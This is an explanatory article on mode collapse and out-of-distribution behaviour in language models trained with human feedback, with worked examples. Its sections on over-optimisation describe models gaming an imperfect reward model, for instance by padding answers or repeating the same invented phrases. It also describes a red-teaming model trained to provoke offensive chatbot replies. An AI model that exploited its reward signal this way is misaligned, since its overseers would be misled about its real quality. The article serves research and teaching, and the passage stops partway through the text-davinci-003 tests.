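# Mode collapse and out-of-distribution behaviour in language models trained with human feedback

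## How RLHF changes what a language model says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and other developers soon adopted it. Researchers and users have blamed RLHF for making answers less varied, an effect called mode collapse, and for odd behaviour that can appear on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the training data. Researchers still disagree about whether these effects are inherent to training on human preferences or come from particular objectives, datasets and training stages.

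### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024). In sampling, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution over all possible answers, and two answers sampled from it can differ.

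A language model asked to name a grey cat might answer Ash with probability 0.5, Smoke with 0.3 and Misty with 0.2, all acceptable names. Entropy measures how spread out this distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its negative base-2 logarithm, which here is about 1.49 bits. It would be 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options, if the names were equally likely, and zero if the model always answered Ash.

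Temperature is a setting that a developer can change when sampling, without further training. The software divides the model's raw scores by a number t before converting them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to sum to one. At t = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Entropy falls to about 1.23 bits. Training can change the order of the probabilities, but no temperature above zero can, so Ash is still the most likely and Misty the least.

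Some narrowing of a model's output distribution improves its text, even without preference training. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) sampled from GPT-2 Large, which had no assistant training, at its unaltered probabilities and got incoherent passages. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled often enough to derail a text. Lowering the temperature suppresses the tail but also reduces diversity, so a fall in entropy is not by itself evidence of damage.

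### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full assistant training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

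Post-training, which covers all training after the base model, changes what the model says. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that became standard, which they used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate answers the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The training objective was still next-token prediction.

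Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones, and treats making up a fact the same as picking a different synonym.

Comparisons between answers provide the missing information about quality. For 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers each. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, or score. Training fits the scores so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, and a gap of one gives about 73%. The rankings are noisy, as contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.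 Reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group with about 70% accuracy.

Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without human answers. For each prompt, the language model samples an answer and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model in small steps, making answers that score better than expected more probable and answers that score worse less probable. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning tunes whole answers, as Lambert stresses, and also shows the model what to avoid.

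### The objective

Maximising the score alone would let the model drift arbitrarily far from ordinary text, so the objective includes a charge for distance. Write π for the model in training and ρ for the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from which this stage starts:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π, ρ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(answer)/ρ(answer)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that are rare under ρ. A larger coefficient β pulls π more strongly back towards the reference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this penalty in early experiments on style and summaries. Ouyang and colleagues kept it, with the SFT model as reference, and trained the final InstructGPT models partly on the original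 pretraining text to limit the drop in performance on standard benchmarks.

In the earlier cat example, suppose raters like Misty best, and the reward model gives that name 1 and the others 0. The table compares three possible results of training, with KL calculated using natural logarithms.

| Outcome | Ash / Smoke / Misty | Entropy (bits) | Average reward | KL | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
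|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reordered | 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Collapsed | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 0.84 |

At β = 1, the reordered model does best of the three. At β = 0.1, the collapsed model does best by a wide margin. The reordered model has exactly the entropy it started with, so a model can learn a preference without losing variety. But the reward term does not encourage variety. Only the KL term does, and only relative to the spread that the reference model already had. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that one purpose of the KL term is to deter the model from "collapsing to a single mode".

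Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. In the objective's exact solution, the reward of each answer depends on the ratio π/ρ, so the developer can substitute that ratio for the reward and fit the model directly to preference pairs. Training raises the ratio for the preferred answer relative to the ratio for the rejected one. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the KL constraint is only implicit, through the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how such a model generalises out of distribution compared with one trained on an explicit reward.

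Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, usually from the SFT model, and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used N = 16 and included the method to separate the effect of having a reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning. The drawback of best-of-N sampling is that it must generate N answers for every one delivered.

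By 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. The Tülu 3 recipe, which Lambert describes, uses SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, on about 10,000 prompts. Some newer recipes train ten or so specialist models and distil them into one. Attributing a finished chatbot's lack of variety to RLHF therefore requires comparing the stages.

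### Calibration

Shifting probabilities also affects calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The usual check plots confidence against the share of correct answers, so perfect calibration appears as a diagonal line. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods using plots of this kind, and DPO was the worst calibrated of them.

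*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version trained with SFT and a version trained with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two did better. The proposed explanation is that next-token prediction uses a "proper" loss, which a model minimises by matching the true frequencies, whereas DPO does not. If that is right, the miscalibration comes from a particular objective rather than from assistant training in general, but three models from one lineage are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion.

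### What mode collapse means

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A mode is a peak in a distribution, here a cluster of common outputs. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as the generator mapping several different random inputs to the same output. It reports that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse, in which the generator might produce many views of the same dog, is common.

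In language models, mode collapse means that probability concentrates on a few answers or patterns when many others would be acceptable. The analogy with GANs is loose. A GAN is meant to reproduce the variety of its training images, so any missing mode is an error, but RLHF is meant to change the starting distribution, so a missing answer is an error only if it was good.

An informal web page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, describes users' complaint that models lose more variety than the assistant role requires. Its examples include prose that all sounds the same, models that steer unrhymed verse towards rhyme, and a failure to produce random numbers. It also reports that raising the temperature no longer helps. This could happen if training makes one answer much more likely than the others. For example, if one answer has a probability of 0.999 and another has 0.001, the first still has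 a probability of about 97% at a temperature of 2. Much higher temperatures bring back the good alternatives, but also the incoherent tail that Holtzman and colleagues described.

Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes it as degradation over generations, in which new models train on text that earlier models produced and the rare parts of the original distribution disappear. Model collapse doesn't require human preferences or a reward. The two processes can overlap, because a model trained on chatbot output may pick up the chatbot's narrowness without any RLHF of its own.

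Kirk and colleagues measure two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is how much answers to the same prompt differ from one another. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored the variety within each set and averaged the scores. Across-input diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. To measure it, they took one answer per prompt and scored the variety of the whole collection. A model that always suggests the name Misty for a grey cat and Jet for a black cat has no per-input diversity on these requests, although its answers differ between them. A model can also have per-input diversity but little across-input diversity, for example if it words each answer afresh but gives every one, on any subject, the same cheerful opening and five bullet points.

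### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

"Out-of-distribution" usually describes a kind of prompt that is rare or absent in the post-training data. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT, whose data was over 96% English, on instructions about code and instructions in other languages. It could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that any conceivable text can serve as a prompt, so deployment is a severe test of this kind of generalisation.

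An answer can also be out of distribution, meaning unlike those the reward model learned to judge, even when the prompt is ordinary. As reinforcement learning changes the model, its answers move away from the ones that raters compared, and the reward model must score text that its training data doesn't cover. Ziegler and colleagues saw this problem in 2019 and used two remedies. The KL penalty keeps answers near the range where the reward model is valid, and fresh comparisons during training extend that range.

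The penalty offers much less protection on unfamiliar prompts. Training computes it only on prompts in the training set, so it does not directly limit how much the model's behaviour changes on others.

### Which narrowing is a loss

RLHF is meant to eliminate some kinds of answers. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% for the base model, GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

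These gains take probability away from text the base model would have written, and a drop in entropy does not show whether the model has lost a false summary or Ash and Smoke. Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing removes wrong or harmful answers, how much removes good ones, and whether training can keep the benefits without losing good answers. Kirk and colleagues found a tension between generalisation and diversity but left open whether it is "fundamental to fine-tuning or a deficit of current techniques".

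## Over-optimised models and the first theory, 2019 to 2022

Two early examples of collapse under RLHF came from models that researchers had over-optimised against a reward model, one on purpose and one by accident.

### A misspelt template and a wedding party

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so at some point a higher score stops meaning a better answer. Over-optimisation is training past that point. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this with their Reddit summariser by training a series of models, each with a different β, against an early version of their reward model. They asked raters to compare the results with the summaries the Reddit posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and under the heaviest optimisation the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' choices.

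The appendix prints eight summaries from a model that had reached a KL of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 1.61 for the fully collapsed cat-naming model. For a post about a broken fridge, the model wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and finished with a sweary plea for help. The other posts cover topics such as gymnastics, old scars and a roommate's rent, yet all eight summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and some spelling of the invented word "thoghtwise". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, as Stiennon and colleagues noted, but variety of wording across posts had disappeared. Because there is only one summary per post, we can't tell from these samples how much the model's summaries of a single post would have varied.

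A bias towards longer summaries in the reward model may be part of the cause. When raters improved a summary by shortening it, the larger of the final reward models scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while humans preferred it 76.4% of the time. The over-optimised summaries are long, but a length bias doesn't explain their spelling.

Over-optimisation is a risk with imperfect scores in general, including those not learned from human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to select summaries by ROUGE, an automatic score that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected by the reward model's score.

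A second case is known only by hearsay. In the forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus retold a story from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, prefacing it with "It was something like this". In this account, OpenAI staff accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the model then steered every story it was given to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano said that the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset and, as far as he knew, had not investigated further. janus gave no samples or numbers, so the story illustrates collapse but is poor evidence of how often it happens. If the story is accurate, this narrowing differed from the summariser's in that the plots converged while the prose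 stayed sensible.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which served as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

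The gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL between the optimised model and its starting point. Two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is not the KL coefficient. The first term describes the early gain and the second the later loss. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a smaller b means that training can go further before quality drops.

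Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL of about 10. The value of b fell smoothly as proxies got larger. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

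Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in the gold score to answers outside the proxy's training data. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any rise in the proxy score would be real improvement, and more optimisation would never lower the gold score. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen optimised models give very long answers to questions that needed short ones. On this account, b measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, and the fitted curves set no limit on how far the gold score can fall. They inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves, since the experiments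 did not measure how unfamiliar the answers were.

If this account is right, fresh comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final gold score. They assumed that the coefficients a and b stay the same from round to round, but did not test this.

The gold model is itself a stand-in for human judgement. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

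A 2024 study cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found the same rise and fall in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

None of these curves measures diversity. Best-of-N sampling can over-optimise without changing the language model's weights, so over-optimisation and mode collapse are separate failures, though a single training run can produce both.

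### Early measurements of lost variety

Two groups measured diversity in this period, though neither was working on chatbots. Both used Self-BLEU, which scores how much each sampled text overlaps with the other samples, so a higher score means less variety.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, ran 17 experiments on GPT-2. Each rewarded texts that met a condition, such as containing the word "Paris" or being rated very positive by a classifier. Plain reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, soon reached a high reward, but the model drifted far from GPT-2 and its samples became repetitive. One read "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". A variant that also rewarded texts for being probable under GPT-2 did even worse. In the "very positive" experiment, its 10,000 samples were all the same sentence,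 which thanked readers for supporting journalism.

The third method they tested was the KL-penalised recipe of Ziegler and colleagues. It did better on average over the 17 experiments, but in the "very positive" experiment two sentences still made up about 80% of the 10,000 samples. The thank-you sentence accounted for 4,418 and a second sentence for 3,560.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained a model to write questions that would provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. A classifier of offensive text supplied the reward. Because a tester wants to find many different faults, the researchers added a KL penalty expressly to stop the model collapsing to a single high-reward question. They varied the penalty's weight, α, and gave the reinforcement learning loss a weight of 1 − α. The table converts α to an approximate β using α/(1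 − α). Entropy here is measured over the distribution of short word sequences across the questions.

| Source of questions | β (approx.) | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 3.7% | 42.3 | 9.20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 8.7% | 49.8 | 8.94 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.67 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 8.92 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 7.63 |
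| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 6.81 |
| Human writers | – | 11.7% | 48.5 | 9.25 |

Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. With the strongest penalty, it raised the success rate by about half and barely reduced variety. A modest cut in the penalty then doubled the success rate again, but variety dropped sharply. At the weakest setting, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned that asking what someone would do if they were invisible worked well. Variety did not fall in proportion to the rise in success, so it seemed that a sensible choice of β could avoid the collapse. Three settings of one model are too few to establish where such a threshold lies in general.

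### The optimum with and without a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, proposed a theory to explain these results. They began with the objective without a KL term, which is the average reward. In the earlier example of three names for a grey cat, raters might like Ash best (a reward of 1.0), Smoke nearly as much (0.8) and Misty least (0). Moving 0.1 of probability from Smoke to Ash then raises the average reward by 0.02. Further moves keep raising it until Smoke has no probability left, so the model with the highest average reward always outputs Ash. If two answers tie for the highest reward, any split between them is equally good, including giving only one of them. Korbak and colleagues cited reports, going back to 2017, of models losing fluency and variety under reward maximisation in video captioning, summarising,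 translation and dialogue.

The argument does not depend on a flaw in the reward. Korbak and colleagues stressed that training would lead to the same single answer even if the reward function captured human preferences perfectly, or if the algorithm explored every possible text. Collapse in this sense is the correct solution to the training objective, so the fault lies in the objective itself. Over-optimisation, by contrast, would vanish if the reward were perfect.

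They considered the objection that a user may want only the best output when translating or summarising. They replied that a full distribution is useful even then, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw on many samples can beat it.

Adding the KL penalty changes the solution. With π for the model in training, ρ for the reference model and r for the reward, the objective is

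J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ρ(y)),

where each sum runs over all possible answers y. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The quantity in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* gives

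J = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is best when the KL is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof and notes that the result was already known from research that treats control as a form of inference.

For the cat names, take β = 0.2. The multipliers are e^5, e^4 and e^0, or about 148, 55 and 1.

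| Name | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × multiplier | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.5 | 1.0 | 74.2 | 0.82 |
| Smoke | 0.3 | 0.8 | 16.4 | 0.18 |
| Misty | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Entropy falls from 1.49 bits to about 0.70. The objective is about 0.90 at this optimum, compared with 0.86 for a model that always says Ash and 0.74 for the unchanged model, so complete collapse no longer gives the highest value. The model now almost never says Misty, as the raters would want. It also says Smoke less often than before, although the raters liked Smoke almost as much as Ash.

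The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the three probabilities are about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09, and the entropy is 1.27 bits. At β = 0.05, Ash has a probability of 0.99, and the entropy is below 0.1 bits.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. The reference model is the prior, and exp(reward/β) acts as the likelihood. Their appendix shows that this reading is exact when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1. The optimum is then the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With a smaller β, the same reward acts as stronger evidence.

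The Bayesian reading also shows how training could remove bad answers without changing the relative probabilities of the good ones. To stop a chatbot from swearing, a developer could define the target as the reference distribution with the probability of every text that contains a curse set to zero. In the cat name example, banning Misty would give Ash a probability of 0.625 and Smoke 0.375, the same ratio as before.

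Korbak and colleagues recommended separating the choice of a target from the task of getting a model to match it, since either can fail without the other. The thank-you sentence that Khalifa and colleagues found illustrates the distinction. Their reward was all or nothing, so the formula multiplies the probability of every very positive text by the same factor, and their relative probabilities should not change. GPT-2 is very unlikely to produce one sentence about journalism in 44% of its very positive output. Khalifa and colleagues' own method, which aims at GPT-2's distribution restricted to texts that meet the condition, gave examples that each appeared once in 10,000 samples. The problem was therefore probably not the KL-penalised objective but the training algorithm, which Khalifa and colleagues found unstable and which likely never got near the optimum.

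Korbak and colleagues went further, concluding from such comparisons that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argued that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, while methods that fit a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning, and so they attributed the good results to the fitting. This seems right about the objective, but it explains less about practice, where a model trained on the better objective can still collapse, as happened with the thank-you sentence.

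### Collapse as a failure of excess

By late 2022, researchers generally thought that too much optimisation caused collapse and that the KL penalty helped prevent it. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had already treated distance from the reference model as something to control, offering a version of their method that adjusts β during training to keep the KL at a chosen value. Perez and colleagues had added the penalty specifically to prevent collapse. Korbak and colleagues had now derived an explanation of why KL-penalised training can "maintain the fluency and diversity" of the original model.

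Gao and colleagues' results fit the first half of this view better than the second. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the model settle earlier, much as stopping training early would. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an early discussion of Korbak and colleagues' result, accepted the Bayesian interpretation but also concluded that an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL.

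The theory had acknowledged gaps. It took the reward model as given, offered little help in choosing β, and did not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL. It also left open how much variety the optimum retains. A positive β rules out complete collapse, but the cat names at β = 0.05 come close to it even without over-training. Later analysis of the same formula took up this problem. The evidence came from a deliberately over-trained summariser, a generator of hostile questions and GPT-2 under artificial rewards. None of these experiments measured the diversity of an assistant trained at the settings a developer would choose for release.

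## The text-davinci-002 observations and their correction, 2022 to 2023

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an influential early account of collapse in a commercial model. It popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models and compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI offered both to paying users. The original title ended with the words "due to RLHF". Within two weeks janus learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and removed those words from the title.

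### Canned answers and a favourite number

janus asked both models "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unaltered. davinci's continuations went in many directions. text-davinci-002 gave a string of near-identical replies, each saying that there is no one answer to this question, and the probability it gave the next token was frequently above 99%. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same reply.

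The model had a few stock answers to this prompt, and the noncommittal one was less dominant than these examples suggested. A reader who looked up the probabilities found that about 36% of answers would open with "There" and usually say that the question had no simple answer. Another 38% would open with "Yes" and 12% with "B", and nearly all of those would say that bugs are real. A second reader, who confirmed the 36% figure, had guessed about 90% from reading the post. Asking for a clear and concise answer raised the share of straightforward replies above 95%.

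janus first suspected overfitting. The training data probably included controversial questions with tactful answers, and the model might have learned to treat any odd question as one of them. That explanation came to seem insufficient after janus tried to generate a story. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had said publicly that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient and had hired a lawyer through him. janus prompted text-davinci-002 to tell the lawyer's side as a "greentext", a terse first-person story in the style of the forum 4chan. In sample after sample the narrator walked out almost at once, even when janus restarted the story from a slightly later point. The main thing that changed was whether the Google employee felt disappointed or relieved.

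OpenAI's raters had probably seen few such stories, if any, and it is hard to see why they would all have ended with an early exit. janus concluded that mode collapse itself generalises out of distribution, meaning that training on ordinary requests had also narrowed the model's output on very different prompts.

The best-known test was to ask each model for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. text-davinci-002 put much more probability on 97 than on other numbers. Small changes to the wording rarely changed the top number, but entirely different wordings often did, usually to 33 or 42. The top number's probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%, whereas an even spread would give each number about 1%.

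People are biased when they make up random numbers, so a model imitating a person might accurately favour some numbers too. janus therefore wrote prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. A reader who repeated the test with a six-sided die found that the model gave six a probability of more than 73%.

Some prompts avoided the problem, so at least some of the missing variety was still in the model. When the text imitated a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter distribution of numbers than davinci did, although this worked much less well when the same code appeared inside a chat. Questions and instructions, the formats that probably made up most of its training data, were very likely to cause collapse. Varied examples in the prompt could also help. Riley Goodside, another user, had posted descriptions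 of the letters of the alphabet, apparently from text-davinci-002, that reused the same few rectangles and lines in different arrangements. janus got fairly accurate descriptions by first showing the model several that each took a different approach.

### Why a higher temperature did not help

Some people suggested to janus that the model merely behaved as if its temperature had been turned down, in which case turning it up should have restored the variety. When janus tried this on the question about bugs, little changed at a temperature of 1.4. At 1.9 the text soon broke down into word salad, but the model followed the same template until the first nonsensical token.

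Suppose, for example, that at some point in an answer the template's next word has a probability of 99%. Ten sensible alternatives share almost all of the remaining 1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share 0.001%.

| Temperature | Template word | Ten sensible alternatives | 50,000 nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 60% | 16% | 24% |

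At a temperature of 1.9, nonsensical tokens are already more likely in total than the sensible alternatives, although each sensible alternative is still more likely than any single nonsensical token. If every position in the text had these probabilities, the chance of generating ten tokens without nonsense would be only about 7%.

janus found something similar in the real model. Most of the likeliest tokens below the top one were reasonable, even where their probabilities had shrunk to nearly zero. Cutting down any token with a very high probability would not be a general repair, because some tokens deserve one, such as the second half of a word. To reverse the change, one would need to know what the probabilities ought to have been.

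The temperature explanation was also doubtful because text-davinci-002's ranking of the integers appeared unrelated to davinci's, and changing the temperature cannot alter a ranking. janus acknowledged in a footnote that davinci may have been the wrong model to compare, since OpenAI had more likely built text-davinci-002 on a newer model, code-davinci-002. But code-davinci-002's number probabilities resembled davinci's and also appeared unrelated to those of text-davinci-002.

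Paul Christiano, the source of the wedding-party anecdote, offered a simpler explanation in the comments. He thought fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to the answer it would give at temperature zero, because that answer is the most likely to be right. Such a general tendency would carry over to unfamiliar prompts without any deeper change in how the model works. He compared the effect to scaling up all the model's raw scores, though he said training does something slightly more sophisticated.

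Scaling up every score by the same factor is equivalent to lowering the temperature, and the result at temperature 1.9 is evidence against this as a full explanation. If training had multiplied the scores by 1.9 or more, sampling at 1.9 would have produced text at least as orderly as the base model's. If the factor had been smaller, the text could have broken down, but the template should have disappeared too. janus saw the template persist until the text broke down. Christiano's account may still explain why the narrowing spread so widely, because it requires only a tendency towards the top answer, not an exact rescaling.

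### Attractors

Temperature acts on one token at a time, but janus was most convinced by the model's behaviour over whole passages. janus borrowed the word "attractor" from dynamical systems theory, where it means a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. In a language model, an attractor is a passage or ending that the text keeps arriving at even after someone changes the words before it.

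To test for attractors, janus took text-davinci-002's answer about bugs at temperature zero, changed a few words partway through, and let the model continue from there. janus first replaced a single word near the start of the answer. The model finished the altered sentence sensibly and ended almost exactly as before, with the conclusion that it is up to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus then made a bolder edit, writing that some people believe in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The final sentence was still identical to the original. After several more edits, the answer changed, suggesting that bugs are probably real, but the model gave the tokens of this new answer very high probabilities too.

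After a small edit, the text generally departed from the template only for as long as the edit required, then returned to it. janus found no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. A base model at low temperature can also be nearly deterministic, but text-davinci-002 differed in returning to the same template from different openings. However, the evidence is a handful of edits to one answer, and janus did not report how often edited passages returned to the template.

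Different kinds of prompt led text-davinci-002 to different attractors, whereas the wedding-party model led every story to the same one. janus suggested that a model might begin with many attractors, which merge as optimisation continues. Christiano thought the reward explained the difference, because a model trained to satisfy requests has a different best answer for each request, while one trained for positive sentiment can use a wedding in any story. His explanation does not require attractors to merge, and nobody tracked a model through training to see whether they do.

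### The wrong training method

On 19 November 2022, janus announced that several credible sources had given evidence that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's documentation called the model an InstructGPT model, and the paper by Ouyang and colleagues had described InstructGPT as a product of RLHF. A side note in an OpenAI blog post did mention that the versions available to users were made with a "similar but slightly different training method". janus had discussed the model's oddities "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and none had objected.

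Later that month OpenAI published documentation that identified the method as FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". FeedME is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to imitate answers written by people and answers from OpenAI's models that raters scored seven out of seven. The documentation mentions no reinforcement learning in FeedME. It also introduced text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with a reward model and PPO.

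Human feedback remained a possible cause of the collapse after the correction, because FeedME uses human ratings to choose which model answers the new model imitates. Keeping only the answers with the top mark could itself narrow the output, if raters consistently gave that mark to one style. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said that the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had already collapsed after RLHF, text-davinci-002 could instead have learned the collapse by imitating them. Outsiders could not check, because they had neither the data nor the models that produced it.

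Three months after the correction, *Conditioning Predictive Models* still cited the post to support the claim that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often exhibit mode collapse, which it called "pretty well-understood". It explained the effect as a failure of exploration, in which training finds a way of answering that earns a high reward and the model gets stuck on it instead of trying others that might be equally good. The claim may well be true, but text-davinci-002 is not evidence for it.

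### Testing a model that did use RLHF

In March 2023 researchers at Conjecture repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003 and reported the results in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They measured the entropy of the next token, counting only the integers from 0 to 100. An even spread over those 101 numbers has an entropy of 6.66 bits, while a distribution that gives one number a probability of 70% has at most about 2.9 bits.

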